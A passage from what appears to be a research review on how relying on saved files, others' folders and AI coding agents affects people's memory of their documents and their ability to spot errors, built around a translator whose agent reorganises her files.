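People who knew they would have to do without the file spent between half and three quarters of a second longer on each word than in the previous round. They were also about twice as likely to report using a memory technique, such as making up a sentence. The change in study time accounted for roughly a quarter of the difference in recall, and the reported techniques for about 40%. Much of the difference remained when Kelly and Risko controlled for either measure. This may be because both measures are crude, but suddenly losing the file may also have unsettled people and reduced their recall. That effect wouldn't apply to an audit, in which the owner still has her folder.

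The loss isn't the same for all kinds of information. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2021), in *The gist of it*, compared lists built around a theme, such as "nurse, patient, medicine", with the same words shuffled across lists. Their last experiment tested 164 people after about three and a half minutes:

| | Shuffled words recalled | Themed words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to have the file | 23% | 41% |
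| Knew they wouldn't have it | 52% | 63% |

People who expected to have the file remembered less of both kinds of list, but in all six experiments they still remembered lists with a theme better than lists without one. In three of the experiments, they were also more likely to "recall" a related word that had never been on the list, such as "doctor". In the last experiment, 44% did so, compared with 20% of those who did not expect the file. The people who expected it had apparently remembered the theme but not the details that would have ruled "doctor" out.

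However, *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) found that relying on a file weakened memory for both the themes of a list and its individual words. The study used a longer list, with six words from each of eight categories in random order. Lu and colleagues' lists had only one or two themes, which were hard to miss. The translator's folder, with its eleven subfolders, is more like the list with eight categories.

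### A missing category and a swapped version

These findings suggest which filing errors an owner would notice. Suppose the translator relies on her folder and can recall any given file with a probability of 25%, about the rate in Kelly and Risko's experiments. If she had made an effort to remember her files, the figure would be 45%. She will remember that a category of six files exists if she recalls at least one of them:

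relying on the folder: 1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%

making an effort to remember: 1 − 0.55⁶ = 97%

Relying on the folder also weakens her memory for categories, but that memory starts out much stronger. This could reconcile the two sets of findings on themes. The calculation overestimates her memory for categories because it treats each file as a separate chance to remember, when somebody who forgets one tax paper is more likely to forget the others. A category with only one file also has no such advantage.

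So the translator would probably notice if all her invoices disappeared, but she could easily miss the loss of a single contract. A swapped version should be even harder to notice, because her memory that she has a lease from 2025 fits the unsigned draft as well as the signed text. The theme may even make the wrong document feel familiar, much as "doctor" felt familiar to people who had read "nurse" and "patient". To tell the two leases apart, she would need to remember the kind of detail that people stop memorising when they trust a file.

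This prediction is based on experiments with word lists, in which Risko, Pereira and their colleagues inserted words but never deleted or swapped any. A deletion may be harder to notice than an insertion because it leaves nothing on the screen to question.

### Expecting a test

If reduced effort is part of the problem, people who know they will need the information might forget less of it. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, examined this in three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied arrangements of pictures on a tablet by dragging each picture into place. They could see either the original or their copy, but not both at once. They could memorise several pictures at a time or look back repeatedly, which counted as offloading. To discourage looking back, the researchers made half the participants wait two seconds each time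 they opened the original.

In the first experiment, people who didn't have to wait looked at the original 3.6 times per arrangement, and those who did looked 2.3 times. The first group worked faster, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. But in a surprise test at the end, they put an average of 5.9 of 12 pictures back in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the group that had to wait.

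In the second experiment, half of each group knew about the memory test in advance. The arrangements now had eight pictures:

| | Correctly placed, no warning of the test | Correctly placed, warned of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Two-second wait | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The warning increased the number of pictures people remembered by about one in both groups, and so did the wait. Warned participants also looked back less, so part of their gain came from offloading less. Offloading still harmed memory, since people who looked back more remembered less. This effect almost disappeared only in the third experiment, among people who knew about the test but whom the researchers forced to offload as much as possible.

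That last result suggests that people can rely heavily on an external aid and still learn the material if they intend to. An owner who plans to audit her agent's work might therefore remember more about her files than one who doesn't. However, even the participants who relied most on the aid dragged every picture into place themselves. When an agent does the filing, its owner may never see most of the files and so can't memorise them.

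### Older and less direct evidence

In the best-known study in this field, Sparrow and colleagues (2011) reported that people remembered information less well when they thought a computer had saved it than when they thought it had been erased. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), parts of that study have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in a large project that repeated prominent social science experiments. The evidence that people remember saved information less well no longer depends on that study, because researchers in Canada, Germany and Israel have since found this effect with different tasks, although much of the work comes from the group at Waterloo.

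Research on satellite navigation is more about skill than memory for particular facts. Margondai and colleagues report that Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found worse spatial memory in habitual users, and a steeper decline over three years. This would fit the pilots who had trouble navigating without their computer. But people who find navigation difficult, or are starting to, have more reason to use satellite navigation, so the association alone can't show that using it caused the decline.

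Margondai and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, that linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that devices damage the mind in general. It doesn't conflict with the file experiments, because a person without cognitive impairment can still not know which lease she signed.

Offloading can also help people learn other material. As Pereira and colleagues recount, Storm and Stone (2015) found that people remembered a second list of words better if they had been able to save the first. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable. By the same logic, an owner who no longer has to sort her contracts might learn more about what is in them.

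But she would have to use the freed attention for that. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling* (2026), some participants could use a reminder or a scheduled email instead of remembering a task themselves. They remembered a video no better than people without such help. They didn't know the researchers would test them on it, and may have let their minds wander, as the pilots did when the computer was navigating.

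### Twenty words and two thousand files

Most of these experiments used lists of about 20 words and tested people within minutes. Risko and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool after months or years, when they remember the original less well. That is plausible for files nobody has opened in that time. But the words meant nothing to the participants, who had typed each one once and had no further use for it. The translator negotiated her contracts and sends her price list to clients, and people presumably remember documents like these much better than random words.

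The participants also had no reason to expect a change, at least the first time. Somebody who asks an agent to reorganise a folder expects changes, so she is more like the people whom Pereira and colleagues had told about the tampering. Between 41% and 72% of those people still accepted the next inserted word. They at least knew what kind of change to look for, whereas an agent may make hundreds of legitimate changes around each mistake.

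None of the experiments involved an agent. They compare people who rely on a file with people who rely on their own memory. The translator relied on files long before she had an agent, so she already had much of the memory loss that these researchers measured. With an agent, she also stops sorting, naming and moving the files. None of the experiments measured what people lose when they give up that work, which also matters for memory of code written with AI.

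## Studies of people finding files in their own and others' folders

Once an agent has sorted the translator's files, she has to use a filing system she didn't make. Researchers in personal information management, the study of how people store and retrieve their own documents and messages, have tested how well people find files in their own folders and in other people's. In these tests, the researcher names a file and the participant looks for it. Success at this task is easier to measure than whether someone notices a misfiled document.

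### A baseline from Sheffield

Bergman, Whittaker and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Folder Structure on Personal File Navigation*, tested 296 people, mostly students and staff at Sheffield University. The researchers knocked on doors in halls of residence, printed each person's list of recently opened documents and filmed the screen as the person went to each file in turn, starting from the desktop. The method is naturalistic because people looked for their own files on their own computers, in folders they had made for their own use. A laboratory task with invented files would give researchers more control, but it couldn't test the knowledge of their own files that people acquire over years.

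Participants found 94% of 1,131 files, in 14.8 seconds on average. They went straight to 79% of the files, which suggests that they remembered where those files were. For another 15%, they opened at least one wrong folder first and took about 28 seconds, compared with 12 when they went straight to the file. They didn't find the other 6%, and in about a third of those cases they immediately said they didn't remember the location and did not look for the file.

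The researchers also estimated how the shape of a folder tree affects speed:

retrieval time in seconds = 4.96 + 2.24 × depth + 0.106 × folder size

In the formula, depth is the number of levels down to the file, and folder size is the average number of items in the folders on the way. One more level adds about as much retrieval time as 21 more items per folder. An agent could use a formula like this to build an efficient folder tree, but depth and folder size explained only 22% of the variation in retrieval time. The researchers deliberately left out what the names meant to the folders' owners, so a tree with a good balance of depth and folder size could still be slow to search for someone who doesn't understand its names.

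The 94% applies to files that people had opened recently. They would presumably do worse with a contract they last opened three years ago.

### Folders that other people made

*File sharing in retrieval perspective*, Falk's thesis at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, is the study closest to the translator's situation. Bergman, Whittaker and Falk published its results in 2014. The study tested 275 people on 860 of their own shared files. Some files were in a repository that the whole group used, and others were email attachments that participants had saved in their personal collections.

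People failed to find 22% of the files in shared repositories and 13% of those in personal collections. Who had created the folder made a bigger difference. People failed 65% less often in folders they had made themselves than in default folders such as My Documents, and less than a fifth as often as in folders others had made.

People failed to find files most often in other people's folders, less often in the default folders that came with the computer, and least often in their own. If they failed to find 20 of every 100 files in default folders, to use an invented figure, they would fail to find 7 in their own folders and more than 35 in other people's. If folders made by an agent are like folders made by another person, letting an agent sort the translator's files could make them harder to find. But she started with 2,000 files in one folder, while the default folders that people used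 in Sheffield held about 19 files on average, so she has much more to gain from any kind of order.

Falk couldn't establish that making a folder itself helps people find files, because nobody assigned participants to a method. People may make folders for the documents they use most and leave the rest wherever the computer puts them. A shared repository may also be larger than a personal collection, and colleagues can rename or move its files without telling anyone. Participants may have known little about some of the shared files because a colleague wrote them.

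A later study, *The scalability of different file-sharing methods* (2020), found a similar gap in a very different group. When 289 people looked for 1,557 of their shared files, they again failed about twice as often in common repositories. *Factors hindering shared files retrieval* (Bergman, Israeli and Whittaker, 2020) used the same data to measure what makes files hard to find. People had more trouble with large collections, deep folders, files in several versions, files that many people shared and files they hadn't opened for a long time. These measurements show which differences matter, but participants had still chosen where to keep their files.

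Israeli's *שיתוף קבצים*, a Hebrew thesis on the same 289 people, includes a finding relevant to the translator's two leases. When a file existed in several versions, people took longer to find it in a common repository, but not in a personal collection. Israeli attributes the delay to the difficulty of telling which version is the latest. People who did their own filing seem to have had less of this difficulty, although the study measured how long they took, not whether they would have spotted a wrong version.

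The thesis also found that people often succeeded with files they hadn't opened for a long time, and that the risk of failure grew over months, not days or weeks. An owner who stops filing may therefore still be able to find her old files for quite a while. But participants were barely aware that common repositories cause problems, even though many had just struggled to find files in one. Someone who has lost track of her files in an agent's folders may not realise it either.

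Some evidence points the other way. In a 2014 study by Massey and colleagues, which Israeli describes, work teams felt that a few simple habits let them manage a shared drive without trouble. The teams were small, their drives held mostly current work, and members knew who was responsible for what. The study relied on how people felt, whereas the Bar-Ilan researchers tested them. Still, it's plausible that people cope well with a small filing system if they know its maker's habits. The translator could likewise learn her agent's naming pattern, if the agent sticks to it.

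### Memory or fit

Falk suggests that people find files more easily in their own folders because actively organising them helps. It could help in at least two ways. To file a contract, the translator has to decide what it is for and which documents it belongs with, and she may remember that decision. Or she may have forgotten it but would make the same choice again, so she looks in the right place first.

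These explanations have different implications for agents. If people find files by remembering where they decided to put them, the translator loses that memory aid whenever an agent files for her, however well it copies her habits. If people rely on folders that fit the way they think, an agent that had learned her habits could put documents where she would look for them, and she might lose very little.

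*Let's get personal* (2019) comes closest to an experiment on this. In a study lasting over three months, its researchers gave 34 people a Google Drive add-on that asked them to choose a personal folder whenever they tried to close an unfiled or unnamed document. The share of documents that people actively filed doubled, and they found documents more often and more quickly when these were in folders they had made. Since the add-on changed what people did, this is better evidence than a comparison of existing habits. But participants still decided which documents to file, and a folder that someone makes is both easier for them to remember and a better fit for how they think.

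Folders made by someone else can still partly suit the person searching them. In one online experiment, participants sorted and labelled short texts for themselves, for someone from their own intellectual community or for someone from a different one. They later searched folders that others had made. Searches were more efficient when the folders' makers had imagined an audience like themselves, even if the searcher came from the other community. People also did better when the labels resembled the wording of the documents. Agents can easily name files after their contents, so an agent's folders might be easier to use than those of a colleague who writes in private shorthand.

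### The case for search

The translator needs to know where a file is only if she goes through folders instead of searching. Bergman, Israeli and Benn (2021) explain in *Why do some people search for their files much more than others?* that people who search can use any detail they remember, can reach a file with a single query, and don't have to organise anything beforehand.

Yet most people rarely search for their own files. In the earlier studies that these researchers review, search accounted for between 4% and 15% of retrievals, and people used it mainly when they had forgotten a file's location. Much faster search engines didn't change this. One reason may be that people navigate folders with the same brain structures they use to find their way in the physical world, and need little language to do it. Typing a query takes language, so it may interrupt work that involves reading and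 writing. Brackenbury, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Files of a Feather Flock Together?*, add that people have to come up with a query unaided, while folders give them new clues at every step. When researchers logged how 12 office workers used folders and challenged them to work without any, they found that some also relied on their folders to think and create.

A minority of people prefer search. In a 2021 paper by Bergman and colleagues, seven of the 65 participants estimated that they searched for about half of their files, compared with 10% for the other participants. These seven also had better verbal memory. People like them should lose less when an agent rearranges their folders, though an agent that renames files may remove the words they would search for.

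These habits could change. *Advanced Topics for Information Retrieval* (2024) warns that the earliest filing studies describe the first generation of personal computer users, and that people adapt as their systems improve. People who grow up asking an AI system for their documents may never come to prefer folders.

Research on email gives less reason to organise things by hand. For *Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (2011), Whittaker and colleagues recorded more than 85,000 actions by 345 people looking for old messages. Their email program offered folders, tags, search and threads, which group a message with its replies. People who had built complex folders relied on them, but the researchers were surprised that "high filers were no more successful at finding messages than low filers" (iTnews, *IBM says email filing a waste of time*). A search took 17 seconds on average, while looking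 through folders took 58 (CBS News, *Email Productivity Tip*).

However, people who relied on search were only slightly more likely to find the message. The software company Newforma (2011) quotes a correlation of 0.15 between relying on search and finding the message, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in success. Heavy filers may also have had a harder task if their mailboxes were larger. *Large-scale analysis of email search and organizational strategies*, based on logs from a popular web email service, found that people with larger mailboxes both organise more and search more.

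Search also suits email better than it suits other files. Every message has a sender and a date, while a scanned guarantee may have only a number for a name. According to IDM's *The folder is not the message*, the researchers also concluded that people file email mainly to clear their inboxes. Someone clearing an inbox probably gives little thought to where she will look for a message later, so she may learn less from filing it than from filing a contract.

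Language models strengthen the case for search. *From Commands to Prompts* (2024) presents a file system that takes requests in ordinary language, so users don't have to navigate folders or remember cryptic names. In its tests, retrieval was at least 15% more accurate than with a traditional file system and 2.1 times as fast. With a good enough system, the translator wouldn't need to know where her files are, but she would still need to know which document she wants. If she asked for her 2025 lease, she might well get the unsigned draft that her agent named "Lease 2025".

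### Folders that software made

No published study appears to have tested whether people can find their own files under folders, tags or names that an AI system produced, though several have tested similar questions.

In the benchmark by Ou and colleagues, agents made more mistakes in the upper level of folders than in the lower one with all three kinds of records. Someone navigating to a file has to choose the upper folder first, so a single mistake there can hide a whole group of related files. The benchmark didn't test people finding files, however, and it doesn't account for folder names, which people depend on to choose a folder.

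*Librarian Agents* (2026) tested AI models, rather than people, on answering questions using folders that an AI had arranged. The models answered 56% of 435 questions correctly with the original folders. Removing the folder structure left accuracy about the same, at 58%, but the models had to process about 50% more text. Shuffling files into the wrong places reduced accuracy to 52%, without increasing the amount of text the models processed. This drop is small compared with the margin of error. If the drop is real, the models made more mistakes without searching more, and a person who trusts a tidy folder could do the same.

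*PaperRouter-Agent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that file research papers into people's existing folders. Five research students tried two systems on their own libraries, with 20 papers each. The first system used only the folder names, and its top suggestions covered 39% of the correct folders. The second also read papers already in the folders, which raised the figure to 61%, or 83% when it could make three suggestions. Folders such as "To Read" remained difficult because they record what the owner intends to do with a paper rather than its topic.

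The students kept their own folders and accepted or rejected each suggestion, so they still made part of the filing decision. If people learn where things are by making that decision, these students should know their folders better than if an agent had built a new folder tree. Zhou and colleagues tested only where papers should go, not whether students could find them later.

People's own folders aren't always well organised, either. In the 50 cloud accounts that Brackenbury and colleagues examined, files that owners considered similar were often far apart, even in accounts that looked well organised. Brackenbury, McNutt and colleagues therefore built a file browser, described in *KondoCloud*, that suggests other files to treat the same way when a user moves or deletes one. In a test with 62 people, those who saw suggestions were more likely to delete related files in other folders. About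 half accepted a substantial share of the suggestions, and some accepted nearly all. The suggestions could fix old filing mistakes, but people who accept nearly all of them may not be judging each file.

### From finding to auditing

In the retrieval studies, the researcher told participants the file's name, so they always knew it existed. The translator gets no list of file names when she audits her agent's work.

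The translator's task is easier than the participants' in one respect, because she doesn't have to remember where she kept her father's tax form to see that it doesn't belong among her own returns. In 15% of the attempts in Sheffield, people opened a wrong folder, saw that the file wasn't there and found it elsewhere. They had forgotten where it was but still knew what they were looking for. These studies are best at measuring whether people know where files are, but that may be the part of her mental model that the translator needs least, since she can open the folders one after another. People could therefore get much worse at finding files without getting worse at recognising errors.

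Missing files are harder to check for, because a search can confirm that a file is gone only if its owner thinks to look for it. When researchers showed 100 Dropbox and Google Drive users ten files each from their own accounts, the users had forgotten that half of the files were there. If an agent had deleted those files, the users would have had no reason to search for them. Some of the files would have been no loss, since 83% of participants wanted to delete at least one, but owners can't decide whether a file matters until they remember it or come across it.

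People who click through folders to find a file also come across files they weren't looking for. In the 2010 study by Bergman and colleagues, participants opened an average of 4.4 folders per retrieval, and a typical folder held about 22 items, so they had roughly 100 names in front of them each time they fetched a file. They spent only about three seconds on each folder and can't have read most of the names. Still, someone who goes through the same folders every week has many chances to notice that a document is missing or has a strange new name. Someone who asks an agent for a file may see only that file. Nobody seems to have measured how much people learn about their files this way. If it's a lot, people who let an agent fetch their files will lose more of that knowledge than people who only let it sort them.

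## Experiments on finding errors in self-made and AI-made work

The retrieval studies didn't test whether people recognise mistakes. Computer code is the best available stand-in for files when testing this. Researchers can plant a known number of errors in a working program and count how many its author finds. They can also agree on what counts as an error, because written instructions state what the program should do. To identify errors in a real folder, they would first have to ask its owner for facts such as which lease she signed.

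Teachers sometimes quiz students about their own programs, but researchers outside education have rarely tested people this way, probably because they assumed that people understand the programs they write. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked a review of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that tested people on code they had written themselves. They then ran such an experiment and included code that people had produced with AI.

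### Three programs and their planted errors

The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, all with at least basic skills in Java programming. The experiment used three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each person wrote one program alone, produced another with the help of an AI chat model, and only read the description of the third. Oertel and colleagues varied which task went with which method. They did not tell participants about the coming test, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

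Participants' programs had to pass the researchers' checks. An experimenter then planted four errors in each, for example by changing a number by one, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. For the third task, participants received a finished program they had never seen, with five errors in it. They searched all three programs for errors with only the task description to help them.

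| | Wrote it alone | Produced it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Share of finds credited to remembering the original code | 59% | 34% | not applicable |

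The modelled times adjust for the task, the order of the tasks and differences between participants, such as programming skill.

People missed 20% of the errors in the program they had made with AI, compared with 11.5% in the one they had written alone, and they took about nine seconds longer to find each error. The evidence that delegation made people worse at finding errors isn't overwhelming. The difference in time per error had a p-value of 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so a repeat of the experiment could easily find a smaller effect or none.

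The evidence that people benefited from taking part is much stronger. They did far better on the program they had made with AI than on one they had never seen. Measured by errors found, this advantage was about 60% as large as the one people had with a program they had written themselves, and measured by time per error, it was more than 80% as large. Taking part meant writing prompts, reading the answers, fitting the code into place and correcting it until it passed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these activities. But it suggests that a translator who argues with her agent about the plan for her folder will be better at checking the result than one who types a single sentence and leaves.

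The chat model's weakness may have helped participants too. When the researchers tested it themselves with only the task description, its first attempt at the grading task failed ten times out of ten. Anyone who used it for that task probably had to work out what was wrong. A model that gets everything right the first time gives people less reason to read its code. Oertel and colleagues mention this possibility, but also the opposite one, that a stronger model's code might be closer to what people expect and therefore easier to understand.

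### Finding errors without remembering the original

After the search, participants said for each error whether they had recognised it because they remembered the original code or had needed to think about it. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives a rough picture of how people found the errors. Out of every 100 planted errors:

| | Found by remembering | Found by thinking | Missed |
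|---|---|---|---|
| Program written alone | 52 | 36 | 12 |
| Program produced with AI | 27 | 53 | 20 |

Working with AI roughly halved the number of errors that people found from memory, but they made up for most of the loss by reasoning, which they could do because they had the task description. For example, if the task description calls for a discount on large orders and the code gives it to small ones, a reader can spot the contradiction without having seen the original code.

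An owner checking her files often has to rely on memory alone, as with the unsigned lease or the old price list. For errors like these, the figures for errors found from memory may be a better guide than the overall detection rates, and they suggest a much larger loss. This is a rough inference, because the figures rely on people's reports of how they found each error, and someone who remembered the original might have found the same error by reasoning.

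Five participants said that writing code helped them check it later, because the mistakes they had made while programming showed them where to look for planted ones. Similarly, someone who once put her father's tax papers among her own might watch for that mistake, but she would never have made it if an agent did all her filing.

People were partly aware that they understood the AI-assisted program less well. Before searching for errors, 12 of the 33 people with usable ratings said they understood their own program better, three said the AI-assisted one, and 18 rated both the same. People who rated their understanding higher also tended to find errors faster. In the interviews, everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Yet screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people had checked the two programs before handing them in, although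 the AI had saved them about ten minutes that they could have spent checking. Ten people, including one who described his approach as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

People who kept more of the model's code took longer to find each error, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. People who did both were especially slow. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the explanation may be that weaker programmers copy more.

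### Students who used an agent

The chat model in that experiment gave people code to read and use, but an agent edits the program itself, which is closer to delegated filing. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. A random half used an agent that changed their code directly and let them accept or reject each change. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

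The students then answered questions about their own programs, mostly from memory. They hadn't known that these questions were coming.

| Question about their own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two fragments is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

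Guessing would score 50% on the question about the two fragments, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. That failure may not matter for programming, because both fragments did the same thing, but it would matter more with the translator's two leases.

Agent users predicted the effect of a change as well as the others did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. If the second explanation is right, this result resembles those with word lists, where people who relied on a file often remembered a list's theme but not its details.

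The agent showed every change and summarised its work, but the students who used it still scored lower on the questions than the chatbot users, who averaged about 84%. Seven agent users accepted changes one file at a time and averaged 78%, while six let changes through by simply sending the next prompt and averaged 62%. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with. The pattern remained when the researchers took this into account, but the groups were so small that it is only weak evidence.

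Agent users understood their code less but did about as well as the other half on the next task, in which everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own program with only the chatbot to help. The agent users started with better programs, which helped them about as much as their weaker understanding hurt them. Similarly, the translator may manage just as well from day to day if an agent leaves her folder in better order, even if she knows less about what is in it.

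This experiment compared using an agent with using a restricted chatbot, not with working alone. It measured what people knew about their code rather than how many errors they could find. It complements the planted-error experiment, which measured error-finding but had no agent.

### Learning to find mistakes

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn to find faults in programs when they have help from AI. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, and gave them 35 minutes for two tasks with it. A random half could use a chat model that could write the entire solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

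The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Using AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

In the picture-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who expected a memory test remembered more. The developers in the study also knew the quiz was coming, according to a summary by Anthropic, where one of the study's two researchers works. The warning therefore didn't prevent the loss, although the developers were also told to work as fast as they could.

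Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see what people had done with the AI, and sorted them by approach:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything and pasted the result | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
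| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and finished fairly quickly. The two people who scored highest let the AI write the code, as did the four who scored 39%, but then questioned it until they understood the result. People who left fixing and checking to the AI scored lowest. The researchers don't claim that these habits caused the scores. Each group is tiny, and a developer who is already confused has more reason to keep asking for repairs.

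Some people typed out the AI's code by hand. They took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin conclude that thinking may matter more than time spent. They also suspect that developers without AI learned to debug by running into errors and fixing them. The median developer without AI hit three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI.

Everyone in the experiment was new to the library, so the results are better evidence about file owners who never learn to compare documents or restore backups than about those who learned long ago and might forget.

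### Two small studies without a clear difference

In two other experiments, students understood code almost equally well with and without AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students were asked to add features to a sports website. With the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, they passed more tests and completed the first part in half the time. They answered 48% of the questions about the code correctly with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students worked on an online shop. Those with AI scored 0.59 out of 1 on comprehension, compared with 0.62 for those without.

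Both studies had so few participants that they could have missed a real loss. Qiao and colleagues also had every student work without Copilot first, so the students had already spent a session in the same code by the time they used it. That earlier session should have raised their scores with Copilot and could have hidden some harm.

Another explanation, which seems more interesting, is that the questions in both studies were mainly about large systems that other people had written, while Balepur et al. and Oertel et al. asked about small programs that participants had just produced. Students who join an existing project don't know most of it, with or without AI, so they have less understanding to lose by delegating. The same would apply to someone who has an agent sort a late relative's files.

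People within the same study differed a great deal. Qiao and colleagues found that, among students using Copilot, the half with better comprehension went back to read the code 4.7 times as often after changing it as the other half did. Alakmeh and colleagues called eight of their students "AI-steered", meaning that AI directed their work, or would have if it had been available. These students scored 0.36 on comprehension, about half as much as the rest. However, three of the eight had no AI for the task, so AI use can't explain their scores. The researchers had also used the students' comprehension answers to sort them into types, so some of the gap comes from the sorting.

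Experiments that I have less detail on point towards a loss.

*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes an experiment in which 69 people answered questions about code they had just written. The median share of correct answers was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. The drop was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why they had written something in a particular way. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 novice programmers, reports better performance but lower retention.

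### Cognitive debt

Programmers call this kind of loss cognitive debt or comprehension debt. The idea extends Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of releasing unfinished code to taking on debt, because it saves time now but takes more time later. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) describes cognitive debt as a gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it for their work. But some researchers use "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for groups, and others use "cognitive debt" for a general decline in mental effort.

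Tavantzis and colleagues distinguish cognitive debt from technical debt, which lies in the code itself, and from intent debt, which grows when nobody records the goals and reasons behind the code. The translator's folder could have all three: a misplaced price list, a forgotten lease and no note of why she kept both contracts. A programmer can usually clear cognitive debt by reading the code, but the translator can't always do so by reading her files.

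In the planted-error experiment, using AI cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, and lengthened the later search for errors by only 30 seconds. With four planted errors per program, people missed about one more error for every three programs when they had used AI. They therefore saved a little under half an hour for each extra error they missed. That is worthwhile if the error would take ten minutes to fix, but not if it would lose them a client.

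The comparison with debt also suggests that the loss of understanding could grow. Someone who understands less of her program might delegate more of the next change, and then understand even less. None of these experiments tested this, because each lasted a single session and participants delegated at most a task or two. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

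### Documents that the agent only moved

An agent that writes a program produces the content, but an agent that sorts a folder works mostly with content that already belongs to the owner, who may have written the documents and used them for years. If someone changed the rate in a contract the translator had negotiated, she would be in much the same position as the people who searched their own programs for errors. She might do better than they did, because the contract matters to her and she has known it for longer than the hour they had with their programs.

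The agent chooses the folders, the names and which copy to keep. For this arrangement, she resembles the people who worked with AI or those who had never seen the program, depending on how much she took part. Delegating the filing should therefore harm her knowledge of what her documents say less than her knowledge of where they are and which version is in use. No experiment has tested this prediction.

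The experimenter planted errors in programs that had worked, so even the participants who used AI had seen a correct version. Someone whose agent misfiles a tax form the first time it sorts her folder lacks that advantage, because no correct arrangement ever existed. Someone with a long-established folder tree is better off, because she can compare the agent's arrangement with her old one.

The participants also knew there were errors to find and had only a short piece of code to search. The experiment measured how likely they were to recognise an error while looking for one, without testing whether they would have looked unprompted. The detection rates of 80% and 88.5% are therefore far too high to expect in an ordinary audit of a folder, even if the difference between them carries over.

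The AI systems in these experiments are also old. Most participants used a chat model and had to help fit its answers into their programs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because their users do even less of the work. The agent that Balepur and colleagues tested still needed about six prompts for a simple game. A current agent can sort a whole folder from one instruction, so its user is much less involved in the work, and that involvement helped participants find errors.

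## Experiments on checking an agent's finished work

People who searched their own programs for planted errors knew there were errors to find. A file owner whose agent reports that it has finished doesn't know whether there are any, and has to decide whether to check and what to check for. Several experiments from 2026 put people in a situation closer to hers, though mostly with code or web research instead of files.

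### Where 43 errors got through

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each do six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, with an agent writing the code. In each round, one program was correct, one contained a silent error and one failed visibly. Participants had to run automatic checks before submitting a program, but programs with silent errors passed these checks. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Rereading the brief, inspecting the code, running it on their own examples and questioning the agent were optional.

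Some of the silent errors resembled filing errors. In one task, the code had to show the current status of several machines, but when a machine appeared twice in the data, it kept the first reading instead of the latest. This is like leaving an old price list in the current folder. Participants fixed this error in 4 of 12 cases. In another task, the code treated a person's attendance at a second class as a duplicate and dropped it, much as the translator's agent dropped her second contract. Participants fixed this error in 3 of 12 cases.

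Overall, they fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. It can't tell us what share of errors people miss in general. The way they missed them is more informative:

| What the participant did | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
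| Tested for a specific problem, but not the right one | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the error, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

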